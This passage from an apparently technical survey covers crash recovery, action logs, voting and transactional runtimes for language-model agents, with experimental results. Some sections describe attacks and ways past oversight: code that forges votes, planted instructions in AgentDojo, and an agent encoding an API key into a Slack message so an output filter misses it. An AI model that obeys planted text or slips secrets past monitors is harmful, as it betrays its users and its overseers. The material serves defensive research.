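- The code alters the executor, which then reports false results. The log no longer matches the world, but the voters still control what the executor receives permission to do.
- The code replaces the voters or forges their votes. No later check is worth anything.

To address the last of these, the voters and the decider run separately from the executor, on infrastructure it cannot reach and under identities it cannot use. For the same reason, model-based voters normally have no direct access to the environment, where an attacker could have planted text to mislead them.

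Even if a voter had access to the environment, the environment could change between the vote and the action. If a shop has one item left, a voter might approve code that subtracts one from the stock, and another customer might buy the item before the code runs. The voter can safely approve only code that guards against such changes, for example by checking and reducing the stock in a single indivisible step.

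Logging and voting take little time compared with the model. When an agent wrote, compiled and ran a small C program in about 30 seconds, it added roughly 80 kilobytes to the log, 70 of which were the agent's standing instructions. The overhead is easier to see without a live model. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a different runtime on stored model responses and found that the version with every safeguard had about one-seventh the throughput of a "fail-open" version, which lets work continue when a safeguard fails.

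### Before the call, after the call and after the result

Suppose the executor's machine crashes after the executor has received permission to order a spare part from a supplier. What the runtime can learn from the log depends on when the crash happened and whether the executor records that it is about to place the order. LogAct has entry types for intentions, votes, commits, aborts and results, but none for the start of execution.

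| Time of the crash | Last entry in LogAct | Last entry if the executor also logs its start | What the log establishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the executor starts the call | Commit | Commit | With start entries, that there was no order; without them, nothing |
| After the supplier accepts the order, before the executor logs the result | Commit | Start | Nothing certain about the order |
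| After the executor logs the result | Result | Result | That the supplier accepted the order |

Without start entries, a runtime that finds a commit but no result cannot determine whether the order was never sent or the supplier is already packing it. A missing start entry proves that the call did not happen, but only if the runtime always writes the entry to stable storage before making the call. Even then, a start entry proves only that the call may have happened, because the machine could have crashed in the short interval between writing the entry and sending the request.

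*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent runtimes, describes a log that records any call with side effects before the tool starts. After a crash, the runtime either gives the model a placeholder result, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or refuses to continue until a person resolves the problem. Calls that never started get the same label, which the catalogue lists as an open problem. The design also treats an entry as written once the operating system has accepted it, without forcing it onto the disk. The entry survives a program crash, but a power cut could erase it, so the design does not fully meet the write-ahead rule.

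If a crash occurs after the supplier accepts but before the result is logged, the runtime cannot determine whether the supplier accepted, and Andreakis proved that no log on the runtime's side can remove this uncertainty. *L3M* (2026) describes another runtime that stores its records before starting the actions they authorise. It relies on the outside service to resolve this case, either by helping to reconcile the records or by accepting a safe retry.

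*Nexus* (2026) presents a platform for running agents and reports an experiment in which an agent crashed partway through six steps, each with an effect at an outside service. The agent's process died after the service had stored the effect of step three but before the agent could report it. All 24 runs, spread across four recovery methods, eventually produced the correct output, but the service recorded 174 effects instead of the expected 144. Checking only the agents' answers would have missed the 30 extra effects. One of the four methods stopped at step three and waited for the caller to request a retry. Nothing ran twice during the wait, but whether the retry then caused a duplicate depended on the service.

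Idempotency keys prevent duplicates, but they don't show the runtime whether an action took effect before a crash. When Xu switched off reconciliation, in which the runtime checks its records against the outside system, there were no duplicates, but the outcome was ambiguous in all 100 crashes that came after an effect.

### A model that reads the log

Balakrishnan and colleagues considered four established methods for recovering the executor and found that each depends on something an agent lacks. For write-ahead logging and durable execution, the missing requirement is mainly a known way to reverse each action.

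State machine replication requires each machine to have a complete, private copy of the data. The machines apply the same commands in the same order, so the others can continue if one fails, and a new machine can catch up by replaying the log. An agent has no private copy of a parts supplier, so if three machines each ran the command to order a part, the supplier would send three parts. Checkpointing requires saving and restoring the environment, which may mean halting everyone else who uses it. Both methods also rely on a repeated computation giving the same result, but a model may give a different result each time.

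LogAct uses replication for the decider, whose only state is the current policy. A replacement can rebuild that state from the log, and two deciders running at once just append the same decision twice. Two drivers would be a problem because each would query the model and append its own intentions. A new driver therefore begins by appending an entry that claims the role. If its claim becomes entry 9 and an intention from the old driver arrives as entry 10, every process ignores entry 10.

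The executor recovers differently because its actions affect the outside environment. After a restart, it does not rerun the last committed intention. It appends a special result recording the restart, and the driver passes this to the model. The model reads the log, proposes code to inspect the environment, and then proposes to finish the interrupted work or reverse it. Every proposal goes through the voters like any other intention. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this semantic recovery.

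For the spare part, the model might search the supplier's list of orders and place the order again if it finds nothing. This saves a programmer from writing a recovery procedure, and it can handle actions that no programmer foresaw. But a late commit can still lead to a duplicate order, as in Li's proof, because the model has only the information that any other program would have. The old executor may also still be running if it has only lost contact, so the outside services must either block it or tolerate repeated calls. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not promise that semantic recovery will leave the system in a clean state.

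### An interrupted task, planted instructions and a team of six

They tested recovery on a task in which an agent had to compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each of about 2,000 folders of code. They repeated the task until a run exceeded a three-minute limit, which happened on the eighth. They stopped that agent after it had finished 1,184 folders, gave its logged intentions to a new agent, and told the new agent to continue without repeating work and to fix any obvious cause of slowness.

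The new agent read the output file, counted what was done, and found that its predecessor's code listed and sorted every file in each folder tree over a network connection. It spent 31 seconds inspecting the work, diagnosing the problem and testing faster code. It then finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds, about 290 times as fast per folder as its predecessor's code.

The result shows that a model can use a log of intentions to resume work it did not start. It does not show how well a model handles an unknown outcome, because the output file held an exact record of progress and computing a checksum twice does no harm. The recovery also ran under the policy that commits everything without a vote, so no voter had to judge a proposed repair. Tests like this one, run by a system's builders on a task they chose, can show that a mechanism works and roughly how much overhead it adds.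 Estimating how often it would fail would require running it on many tasks, with crashes at many points and with services the builders do not control.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran a larger test of the voters on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. The test compared a model from 2024, which followed the planted instructions in nearly half the attacks, with a newer one.

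| Model and voters | Benign utility | Successful attacks | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 model, no voters | 81.4% | 48.2% | 6.7 s |
| 2024 model, rule-based voter | 49.5% | 1.4% | 10.6 s |
| 2024 model, rule-based and model-based voters | 78.4% | 1.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no voters | 91.8% | 0% | 13.3 s |

The rules alone blocked so many legitimate actions that the agent completed only half its ordinary tasks. The model-based voter reviewed the intentions that the rules had rejected, together with the user's request, and an intention could proceed if either voter approved it. This brought benign utility back to within 3 percentage points of the unprotected agent's. The remaining 1.4% of attacks needed only a text reply, so there was no action for a voter to stop.

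The low attack rate is little evidence of how the rules would handle unfamiliar attacks, because a model wrote them after examining the 2024 model's own runs on the benchmark. The result of the appeal is more informative. The voter used the same vulnerable model and read outputs that might contain the planted instructions, so the appeal could have let attacks back in, but attacks did not succeed more often. The newer model appeared after the benchmark, and Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it on similar attacks.

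In a third experiment, six agents added type annotations to a large Python codebase. When a supervising agent read all their logs and sent them advice, the team completed 17% more files in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens. The supervisor shared solutions to common set-up problems and warned agents away from files that others had already done. These gains are a useful by-product of keeping a log, but they don't show whether an agent can recover from a crash.

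### Finding the action that undoes another

LogAct leaves the model to work out how to reverse an action after something has gone wrong. Other prototypes try to routinely pair each action with a compensation, but they are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any rollback mechanism.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early runtime built on the idea that people judge a finished result more easily than proposed code. The agent acts first, and the user then keeps the result or undoes it. For a call to an outside service, GoEX looks up the reverse call in a stored table, the reversion set, or has a model generate one if the table has no match. It then records whether the reversal worked, so that the model should be "wrong at most once". Even one failure may be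 too many if the reversal was meant to restore a deleted archive. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions listed there.

GoEX can also test a reversal before anyone relies on it. For a database, a model writes the action, its reversal and a small imitation of the database, and the runtime tries them out in an isolated container. This catches plain mistakes, but the imitation may leave out whatever would make the reversal fail on the real data. Keeping an ordinary database transaction open until the user decides is more dependable. For files, GoEX can use git's version history. When no reversal exists, as with email, GoEX limits the possible damage by searching the user's request for the name of a service and restricting which services the agent can reach. Patil and colleagues don't measure how often the generated reversals work.

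*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) moved the search for compensations to the planning stage. After a person approves a plan, such as an itinerary, a model generates the program to carry it out, with one agent to perform each step and another to compensate for it. If a step fails, the compensating agents run in reverse order, as in a saga. A separate agent validates each step's output after the step has run, and the system registers the compensation only after that validation. A crash between the step and the registration could leave a hotel booking that the system has not listed for cancellation.

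Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems about a family dinner and a wedding, which they had also given to four early-2025 models without SagaLLM. "Compensation" in these tests meant correcting a timetable, not cancelling real bookings. In one problem, an accident triples travel times near an airport while a driver is on the road. DeepSeek R1 planned to send the driver to the airport at 1:00, although under the original schedule he had reached it by 12:40 and left again at 12:50. SagaLLM keeps a record of completed actions and recalculates only the rest of the journey. If the driver has covered 10 minutes of a 40-minute trip, the new total is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, although they call GPT-o1's schedule feasible. They give no success rates over repeated runs.

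*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the recovery procedure out of the model. RAC intercepts every tool call, logs it as pending before the tool runs, and then marks it as completed or failed. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the error looks temporary, and otherwise asks a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, ordinary code goes through the log and compensates for the earlier calls in reverse order. The agent's model then receives a report and continues from there.

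RAC looks for a compensation in the developer's settings and in the tool's description, where the tool's developer can name a matching tool, such as "cancel_flight" for "book_flight". If neither names one, RAC queries a model. It must also find the right inputs for the compensation, such as the confirmation number the airline returned with the booking.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a plain agent, and an agent whose instructions explained how to recover. On five scheduling and logistics tasks whose descriptions mentioned the possible failures, RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens per task and SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000. But the plain agent also solved all five with at most 24,000 tokens, so these tasks give little reason to add a recovery system. The differences were clearer on three tasks with failures that the descriptions did not mention. The table shows how many of three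 runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Unexpected failure | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines in a job schedule break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight task tests compensation most directly because the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, all four systems failed in all three runs. With permanent breakdowns, however, the plain agent succeeded three times with the stronger model, up from none. Perera and colleagues attribute the declines to hallucination, but caution that firm conclusions need more results.

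Three runs are very few, since a system that succeeds only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about once in twenty attempts. The SagaLLM results need further caution because the published code did not run, and the figures describe a version that Perera and colleagues repaired. That version sometimes got stuck making new plans. In one test without limits, it went through ten rounds of planning, performed some 34,000 unnecessary compensations, and aborted after five million tokens.

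RAC has two weaknesses that these tests did not measure. First, a timeout looks like a temporary error, and the published algorithm does not check whether the first attempt took effect before retrying, so a slow payment could go through twice. Second, if RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, so it treats a sent email as though it had changed nothing. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because an error for every missing reversal would block harmless operations such as printing text to the screen. They leave alternatives, such as asking the user or having a model judge whether a tool has side effects, to future work.

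## A prototype that holds back effects until the whole task is checked

### A leak that no single call reveals

LogAct's voters judge one action at a time, and an approved action takes effect as soon as it runs. *Cordon* presents a prototype that holds back a task's effects and checks them together. In its main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads the application's logs, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. The logs contain an API key, which programs use like a password to access a service, and the key can reach Slack through the summary.

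Each call looks harmless because diagnosing an outage requires reading logs, shell commands are routine, and the team expects a message. A filter on outgoing messages would catch a literal copy of the key but could miss one the agent had encoded.

Chen and colleagues formalize the difficulty. Let π(H) be the part of an agent's history H that a safety mechanism can observe. If a harmful history H and a harmless history H′ have π(H) = π(H′), the mechanism cannot reliably decide whether to let the effect through. Suppose the Slack message contains a long string of letters and digits that is the encoded key in H but identifies a software build in H′. Only a mechanism that can observe where the string came from can distinguish the two histories.

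### The shadow copy, the outbox and the manifest

Cordon intercepts each call after its arguments are known but before it has any effect. It assigns the call to a transaction, which normally covers a whole task and can span many exchanges with the model. A new transaction starts with each new task and whenever the user changes what the agent is allowed to do.

Cordon keeps local changes in shadow state, a private version of the workspace. In the example, the note on the outage exists only there until the commit. If the agent reopens the note, Cordon supplies the staged version, so the agent can build on its own work while everyone else still sees the old files.

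Shell commands need more preparation because a command's text may not show which files it will change. Cordon copies the workspace to a temporary folder, adds the changes staged so far, and runs the command there in a sandbox, which has no network access by default. It then stages every file the command created, altered or deleted. To save time, its snapshots exclude several folders that change often, including the one where git keeps a project's history. A git commit mainly changes that folder, and *Cordon* does not explain how the change would reach the real workspace.

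Cordon holds effects outside the workspace in an outbox. The entry for the Slack message records its destination, its content, the results it came from, any authorisation, an idempotency key, and whether Cordon has released it. The agent's final answer to the user also counts as an outside effect.

The sandbox has an exception that seems to bypass the outbox. If a tool is declared as needing the network, Cordon lets the command reach a list of permitted hosts through a proxy, which records the traffic. The command presumably gets responses while it runs, so its requests must go out before the whole task is checked. If a request changed something on the host, Cordon would have recorded the request but not held back the change.

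Before committing, Cordon writes a manifest that lists the staged files, the planned deletions, the waiting effects and the proof of validation. It changes the real workspace only after writing this manifest. Like log records under the write-ahead rule, the manifest lets the runtime find out after a crash what it was about to do.

### Tracking which result influenced which action

To detect the leak, Cordon keeps a lineage graph, a record of which results influenced later results and actions. Cordon gives each tool result an identifier and adds a link when a later operation summarises that result, passes it to a command or uses it in a message. In the example, the links form a path from the log to the summary to the Slack message, even if the summary no longer contains the key.

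A runtime can observe a command that reads one file and writes another. Tracing lineage is harder when the model reads the log and composes the message itself, because the log is then one of many texts in the model's context. *Cordon* requires lineage to survive paraphrasing but doesn't measure how often its links are missing or wrong. A missing link can let a secret out. To be cautious, the runtime could treat everything the model writes after reading the log as derived from it, but then even "37 requests timed out" would count as secret.

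*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simple tracker can miss a source's influence on an agent. A web page can change which tool an agent calls without any of the page's content appearing in the call. An agent can also save a confidential forecast to memory and use it in a report three days later, by which time a tracker that covers only one session has lost the source.

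Their auditing tool, NeuroTaint, compares meanings as well as words. It tests whether a suspected source influenced a decision by removing or altering that source and checking whether the agent would still have made the call. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier approach called FIDES. FIDES follows known paths between tools, so it also flags harmless research tasks in which an agent reads a web page and writes a report.

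NeuroTaint audits the log of a finished run. For most agents that is too late to prevent harm, but a runtime like Cordon could run such an audit just before the commit, while the effects are still held back.

Results from a different setting are less encouraging. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) traced sentences in agents' answers back to their sources, which could be the user's prompt, a web page or the model's own knowledge. Its method identified the right type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which of three models wrote them. The samples were small, at 63 to 70 Chinese sentences per model. Word-matching methods performed very badly because the models had rephrased almost everything. Even at LMLineage's accuracy, a lineage graph would be a weak basis for deciding which messages to block.

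### The commit condition

Chen and colleagues state the condition for committing a transaction T as follows:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here E is the set of outside effects, W the local writes and D the local deletions. The constraints Cₜ = (Iₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t. In words, Cordon may commit a transaction only if it is valid under the current constraints, all its outside effects are still being held back, and all its local changes are still reversible.

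The time of the check matters because permissions can change during a task. If the user withdraws the agent's permission to post to Slack after the agent has written a message, the message fails the check.

Nine rules define a valid transaction. One forbids any path in the lineage graph from a secret to a destination not authorized to receive it. Under another, untrusted input, such as text from a web page, cannot justify a change to sensitive files unless the transaction passes validation under the current constraints. A person's approval covers one object, one action, one destination and a limited time, so permission to post one summary does not extend to the next.

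In the outage example, the graph links the log to Slack, and the channel has no authority to receive the key, so the transaction is invalid. If Cordon aborts it, the message never leaves the outbox, and the note on the outage is discarded with the rest of the shadow state, even though the note may have been fine. Cordon can instead hold the message and ask a person to decide.

One of the nine rules requires that every operation with side effects either be part of the transaction before commit or be recorded by Cordon as a boundary violation. The second option weakens the rule, because a plugin that changes an outside service over its own connection could comply if Cordon merely recorded that it had run. Cordon can also reject such plugins, which is safer but leaves the agent with fewer tools.

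### Recovery after a crash

After a crash, Cordon reads the last recorded state of the transaction and of each effect in the outbox. A receipt in the table is a durable record that some part of a command has run.

| Last recorded state | What Cordon does |
| --- | --- |
| Prepared, with no receipts | Aborts automatically |
| Executing, with some receipts | Leaves the transaction for a person to review |
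| Validating | Runs the validation again |
| Precommit, with a manifest | Finishes the local changes if the staged files and their targets still match the manifest; otherwise rolls back |
| Effect pending or ready for release | Keeps it pending |
| Effect cancelled | Keeps it cancelled |
| Effect dispatched | Does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed; otherwise marks it for audit or compensation |

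A crash during execution needs human review because Cordon cannot prove how far the command got. This seems overcautious for a command that only changed files in the temporary copy, since Cordon could discard the copy and start again. Review makes more sense for a command with proxied network access, because it may have reached an outside service before the crash.

For dispatched effects, Cordon risks a missing message rather than a duplicate. If the machine fails just after Cordon marks the Slack message as dispatched, Cordon does not resend it merely because no confirmation arrived. Evidence of failure is hard to obtain because a message that is absent from the channel now may still appear later, as Li's proof about late commits shows.

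If Cordon marks an effect as dispatched only after sending it, a crash between the two steps leads to a second message under the rule for ready effects, unless the service recognises the idempotency key. Outboxes usually have this weakness. Trofimov and Novikov similarly rate Cordon's protection against duplicated effects and orphaned compensations as partial because it relies on assumptions about how the tools behave.

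### Forty-five risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon in a commercial agent runtime with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They built 45 workflows that cover five kinds of risk:

- writing to a sensitive file;
- writing to a sensitive file through a command;
- sending out a secret from the session;
- running a command that sends out something derived from a secret;
- deleting a large number of files.

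They combined these risks with nine kinds of existing defence, including prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters. For each kind, they wrote an adapter that imitates its decision logic.

| Protection | Stopped before commit | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters for existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison favours Cordon. The test ran each adapter on only the five workflows assigned to its kind of defence, so the 14 is a total for nine defences working separately. A company would normally combine several of them, such as a sandbox, an output filter and human approval, and the test does not show how many workflows that combination would stop. The adapters are also not the commercial products, which may perform better or worse. The same group designed the system, its rules and the workflows that break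 those rules, so a perfect score is little evidence of how Cordon handles risks they did not think of.

Two of the workflows show where some of the advantage comes from. In one, an agent working on a checkout problem reads a setup note and runs a routine-looking helper command that adds a line to the configuration of SSH, a program for logging in to other machines. In the other, a clean-up command stays inside the permitted workspace but deletes more files than the policy allows. Cordon catches both because it runs the command on a copy and inspects the changes before applying them. Neither case obviously needs the lineage graph. Chen and colleagues don't report results without the graph, so it is hard to tell how much the graph contributes to the 45.

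All 45 results also depend on Cordon being able to observe the relevant changes. To connect it to another agent framework, a developer has to declare what each tool reads, writes and sends out, and which actions need approval. The tests don't show what happens when a declaration is wrong.

### Task times, rollback and ordinary work

Chen and colleagues measured speed on the same 45 workflows. They compared a plain agent with three settings of Cordon, in which approval requests were always granted, always denied, or granted in some cases and denied in others.

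| Setting | Mean task time, with approval waits | Model calls | Tokens | Approval requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent | 25.55 s | 162 | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Cordon, all approved | 31.35 s | 119 | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Cordon, all rejected | 23.64 s | 125 | 1.42 million | 36 |
| Cordon, mixed | 31.12 s | 127 | 1.45 million | 40 |

Excluding approval waits, Cordon's mean times were 18 to 19 seconds, 24.6% to 27.9% shorter than the plain agent's. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to stopping unsafe runs before the agent makes more model calls. This explanation fits the runs with rejections better than those in which every request was approved, although the fully approved runs made the fewest model calls.

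Ordinary tasks rarely end in a rejection, so they would not save time this way. Cordon's own work took up 22% to 23% of the running time without approval waits. If that share were the same in a task that ran to completion, Cordon would make the task take nearly 30% longer. Approval waits were short, at about 12 or 13 seconds per task when every request was approved. They would be much longer if the person were away from the desk, and approving everything would give little protection.

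To test rollback, Chen and colleagues scripted five tasks in which an agent makes a bad change, and ran each three times without a model. After undoing the change, they checked whether the work could continue. They compared Cordon with git commands. Git's restore and reset commands return tracked files to an earlier version but leave new files in place, and its clean command removes the new files.

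| Method | Median time to undo | Median time including the failed step and the check | Leftover differences (median) | Work could continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Cordon's undo step is fast because it mostly discards staged changes, but the whole sequence took longer than with git because Cordon does its bookkeeping before the failure. Git's reset and clean commands failed only on the task in which the agent had changed file permissions, which git does not fully restore. An ordinary copy of the folder, with its permissions, might have passed all 15 checks, but the table doesn't include that baseline. The failures in the trials were mistakes by an agent, not crashes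 during a commit, so the trials don't test the recovery rules.

Chen and colleagues used two existing benchmarks to test whether Cordon interferes with harmless work. On a subset of τ-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers, the plain agent solved 87.5% of tasks and the agent with Cordon solved 90%. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, both solved every task. Chen and colleagues give no task counts. If each τ-bench task ran once, the smallest subset that fits both percentages has 40 tasks, and the difference would be one task. The results suggest that Cordon does not greatly reduce an agent's success rate. They do not include task times or the number of approval requests, so it remains unclear how often Cordon would interrupt people during harmless work.

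### Tasks that need a real reply

*Cordon* does not specify what response the agent gets when its message goes into the outbox. If the agent gets a queue acknowledgement, as in the runtime built by Mohammadi and colleagues, it must not treat that as proof of delivery. Otherwise it may tell the user that the engineers know about the outage while the message is still waiting in the outbox.

An acknowledgement also cannot contain information that the outside service has not yet returned. In an example from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent issues a refund, receives the identifier R42, and must quote it in a notification. While the refund is waiting in an outbox, R42 does not exist. The agent could write a placeholder, and the runtime could release the refund first and fill in the identifier before sending the notification. This would work because the agent doesn't need the identifier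 to choose its next step, but not if the payment company might refuse the refund and the agent would then have to find another solution.

A placeholder does not help an agent debug a live system. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kubernetes, software that runs programs on a cluster of machines. An agent that changes the cluster's configuration has to see how the cluster responds before it can continue. A staged configuration file cannot show whether a service has started working again, and nobody can copy a live cluster and its users as Cordon copies a folder. Negotiation has the same difficulty, and Trofimov and Novikov note that neither a quote nor a provisional hold solves it.

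If every message to the user waits for the commit, an agent cannot ask which of two services to restart and act on the reply in the same transaction. The agents in τ-bench converse with simulated customers, so Cordon must have released some of their messages partway through the task. A developer can split a task into several transactions, with a commit wherever the agent needs a reply, but a later check can then no longer stop the effects of earlier transactions.

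CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' runtime for several agents working at once, makes most changes immediately. Each tool first saves whatever it would need to reverse the change. Before deleting a database, for example, it saves the database's structure and contents. To reverse a change to a Kubernetes cluster, CoAgent reapplies the previous configuration. It still holds back actions that can't be reversed, such as payments and external emails. The agent gets real responses to the changes it makes immediately, but those changes also affect everyone else who uses the cluster. If a bad configuration makes a shop reject orders for a minute, restoring the old one does not recover those orders.

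## Experiments with speculative branches and concurrent agents

Agents sometimes act speculatively, before anyone knows whether the action will be needed. An agent planning a trip might pursue three itineraries at once and keep the best one. This always means discarding some work, so the runtime has to clean up after every rejected branch. A runtime might also guess the agent's next call and start it early to save time. In that case there is work to discard only if the guess is wrong, which leaves behind a call that the agent never made.

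### How Atomix decides when a transaction may commit

Atomix, the runtime built by Mohammadi and colleagues, treats each branch as a separate transaction. The controller that runs the branches commits the winner and aborts the others. Atomix then discards or compensates for the losing branches' effects, depending on each effect's class. Because reversible calls run immediately, four branches that each reserve a hotel hold four real reservations until the controller chooses a winner.

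Atomix uses the same procedure for agents that work on the same data.

1. It gives each transaction an epoch, a number from a counter that only goes up.
2. As the agent works, Atomix records its read scopes, which are the resources it has looked at, and its effect scopes, which are the resources it may change. It also notes each resource's version at the first read.
3. When all calls have returned, the orchestrator, which schedules the agents' work, seals the transaction. If a call adds a read or an effect after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
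4. Each resource has a frontier, a number that shows how far work on it has progressed. The orchestrator may raise the frontier to epoch e only when every transaction on that resource with an epoch below e has committed or aborted.

A sealed transaction T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T)

R(T) contains everything that T read or may change, and e(T) is the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects. Atomix first requires that no earlier work on any of these resources can still arrive. It then checks that nothing T read has changed since, and runs any further checks the developer has added. If T passes, Atomix commits it and releases the effects it has held back.

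Suppose one agent is cancelling order 17 while another is changing its delivery address, and Atomix stages both changes.

| Event | Frontier of order 17 | Version of order 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cancelling agent (epoch 1) and the address agent (epoch 2) both read the order | 1 | 0 |
| The address agent finishes first, but its epoch is above the frontier, so it waits | 1 | 0 |
| The cancelling agent finishes and commits | 1 | 1 |
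| The orchestrator raises the frontier, and the address agent now meets the commit rule | 2 | 1 |
| Atomix finds that the address agent read version 0, and aborts its transaction | 2 | 1 |
| The address agent tries again with epoch 3, and reads that the order no longer stands | 3 | 1 |

Without these checks, the shop could end up with an order that is both cancelled and on its way to a new address. The version check is the main safeguard in this example. If the address change had committed first, the cancelling agent would have found that the data it had read was out of date and tried again, and the result would also have been consistent. The frontier adds a fixed sequence, so an email about the order cannot go out while an earlier transaction on that order is still open.

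Atomix depends on the orchestrator to raise each frontier at the right time. In control tests, raising it too early caused a violation in all 200 trials, and never raising it blocked all 200. Atomix also depends on adapters, short pieces of code that specify each tool's scopes and class of effect. Scopes that were too narrow led to 66 violations in 200 trials. Overly broad scopes caused no violations, but they make unrelated work wait.

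### Recovery from injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks of τ-bench, using GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. Each tool call had a fixed chance of a fault, such as a timeout, a duplicate delivery, or a reply lost after the tool had acted. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates, leftover effects or unresolved compensations.

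The experiments compared Atomix with simplified versions of older methods, reimplemented for the same test program. Checkpoint-replay restores the workflow's saved state and runs the workflow again. In try-confirm-cancel, a tool first makes a provisional change and later confirms or cancels it. The table gives the percentage of clean successes. WebArena consists of tasks on websites, and OSWorld of tasks in desktop programs.

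| Method | τ-bench, 10% faults | τ-bench, 30% faults | τ-bench, about 12%, in bursts | WebArena, 30% | OSWorld, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomix | 73 | 57 | 67 | 57 | 37 |
| Checkpoint-replay | 63 | 53 | 57 | 53 | 37 |
| Locks with an undo log | 33 | 3 | 50 | 48 | 32 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40 | 3 | 60 | 18 | 6 |
| Saga | 37 | 7 | 43 | 10 | 4 |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 23 | 7 | 40 | 22 | 9 |
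| Atomix without frontiers | 30 | 3 | 47 | 8 | 0.5 |
| No protection | 27 | 0 | 60 | 3 | 0 |

Each τ-bench figure comes from 30 tasks. At a 30% fault rate, Atomix succeeded cleanly on 17 and checkpoint-replay on 16. The two were effectively tied there and in a larger comparison at a 10% rate, with 67 clean successes for Atomix and 61 for checkpoint-replay in 114 trials.

Atomix's large lead over the remaining methods depends on the test. When faults came in bursts of three, an agent with no protection reached 60% and Atomix reached 67%. On the other two benchmarks, which used only ten and seven tasks, locks with an undo log came within about ten percentage points of Atomix. The row without frontiers is hard to interpret. These tasks ran mostly one at a time, so frontiers should have made little difference, and the version without them probably lacked other protection too. In a separate synthetic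 test, that version failed mainly on duplicate deliveries.

Further runs tested one type of fault at a time, at a 10% rate. With only duplicate deliveries, the unprotected agent did best, at 73%, and Atomix reached 67%. With only lost replies, Atomix reached 63%, checkpoint-replay 57% and the unprotected agent 30%. Most of Atomix's lead therefore comes from calls that took effect even though the agent received an error. The shop's database ran inside the test program, where a runtime can undo the first attempt or recognise it, but an outside payment company may allow neither.

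### Contention, unsent emails and a combined test

To test contention, Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents make conflicting changes to the same orders, with a short artificial pause for planning between reading and writing. In the table, a conflict is a pair of committed changes that could not have resulted from running the agents one at a time, in any order. Each method ran 100 times.

| Method | Conflicts per run | Mean wait, same orders | Mean wait, different orders |
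| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| Lock for each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| No coordination | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Optimistic concurrency control matches Atomix in every column of the table. Mohammadi and colleagues count its rejected commits as a disadvantage. There were three per run when a real model planned for four agents. But Atomix also aborts and retries transactions whose reads are out of date, so the difference is probably smaller than it looks.

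The workflow lock delays agents even when they handle different orders. With 64 agents and one global lock, the wait grew to about 2.4 seconds per task, while Atomix still had no wait. Locking only the order being handled, from the read to the write, would avoid this delay, but none of the lock methods compared appears to do that.

In the email test, a workflow prepared a message and then aborted because of a failed tool, a losing branch, a stale read, a veto before commit, or a timeout, with 100 trials for each cause. Atomix released none of the 500 invalid emails, and in a companion test it delivered all 500 valid ones. Zero leaks in 500 trials is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 0.74%. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid emails (60%) went out because Atomix no longer held them back.

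In the combined test, four agents worked on two orders, and faults occurred between each agent's change and an irreversible confirmation message. A run was clean if it had no conflicting or stale changes, no wrongly sent confirmations and no duplicates. Each figure for clean runs is based on 300 runs.

| Method | Invalid emails released, of 500 | Clean combined runs, 10% faults | Clean combined runs, 30% faults |
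| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomix | 0 | 84% | 65% |
| Optimistic concurrency control | – | 82% | 62% |
| Lock for the whole workflow | – | 81% | 62% |
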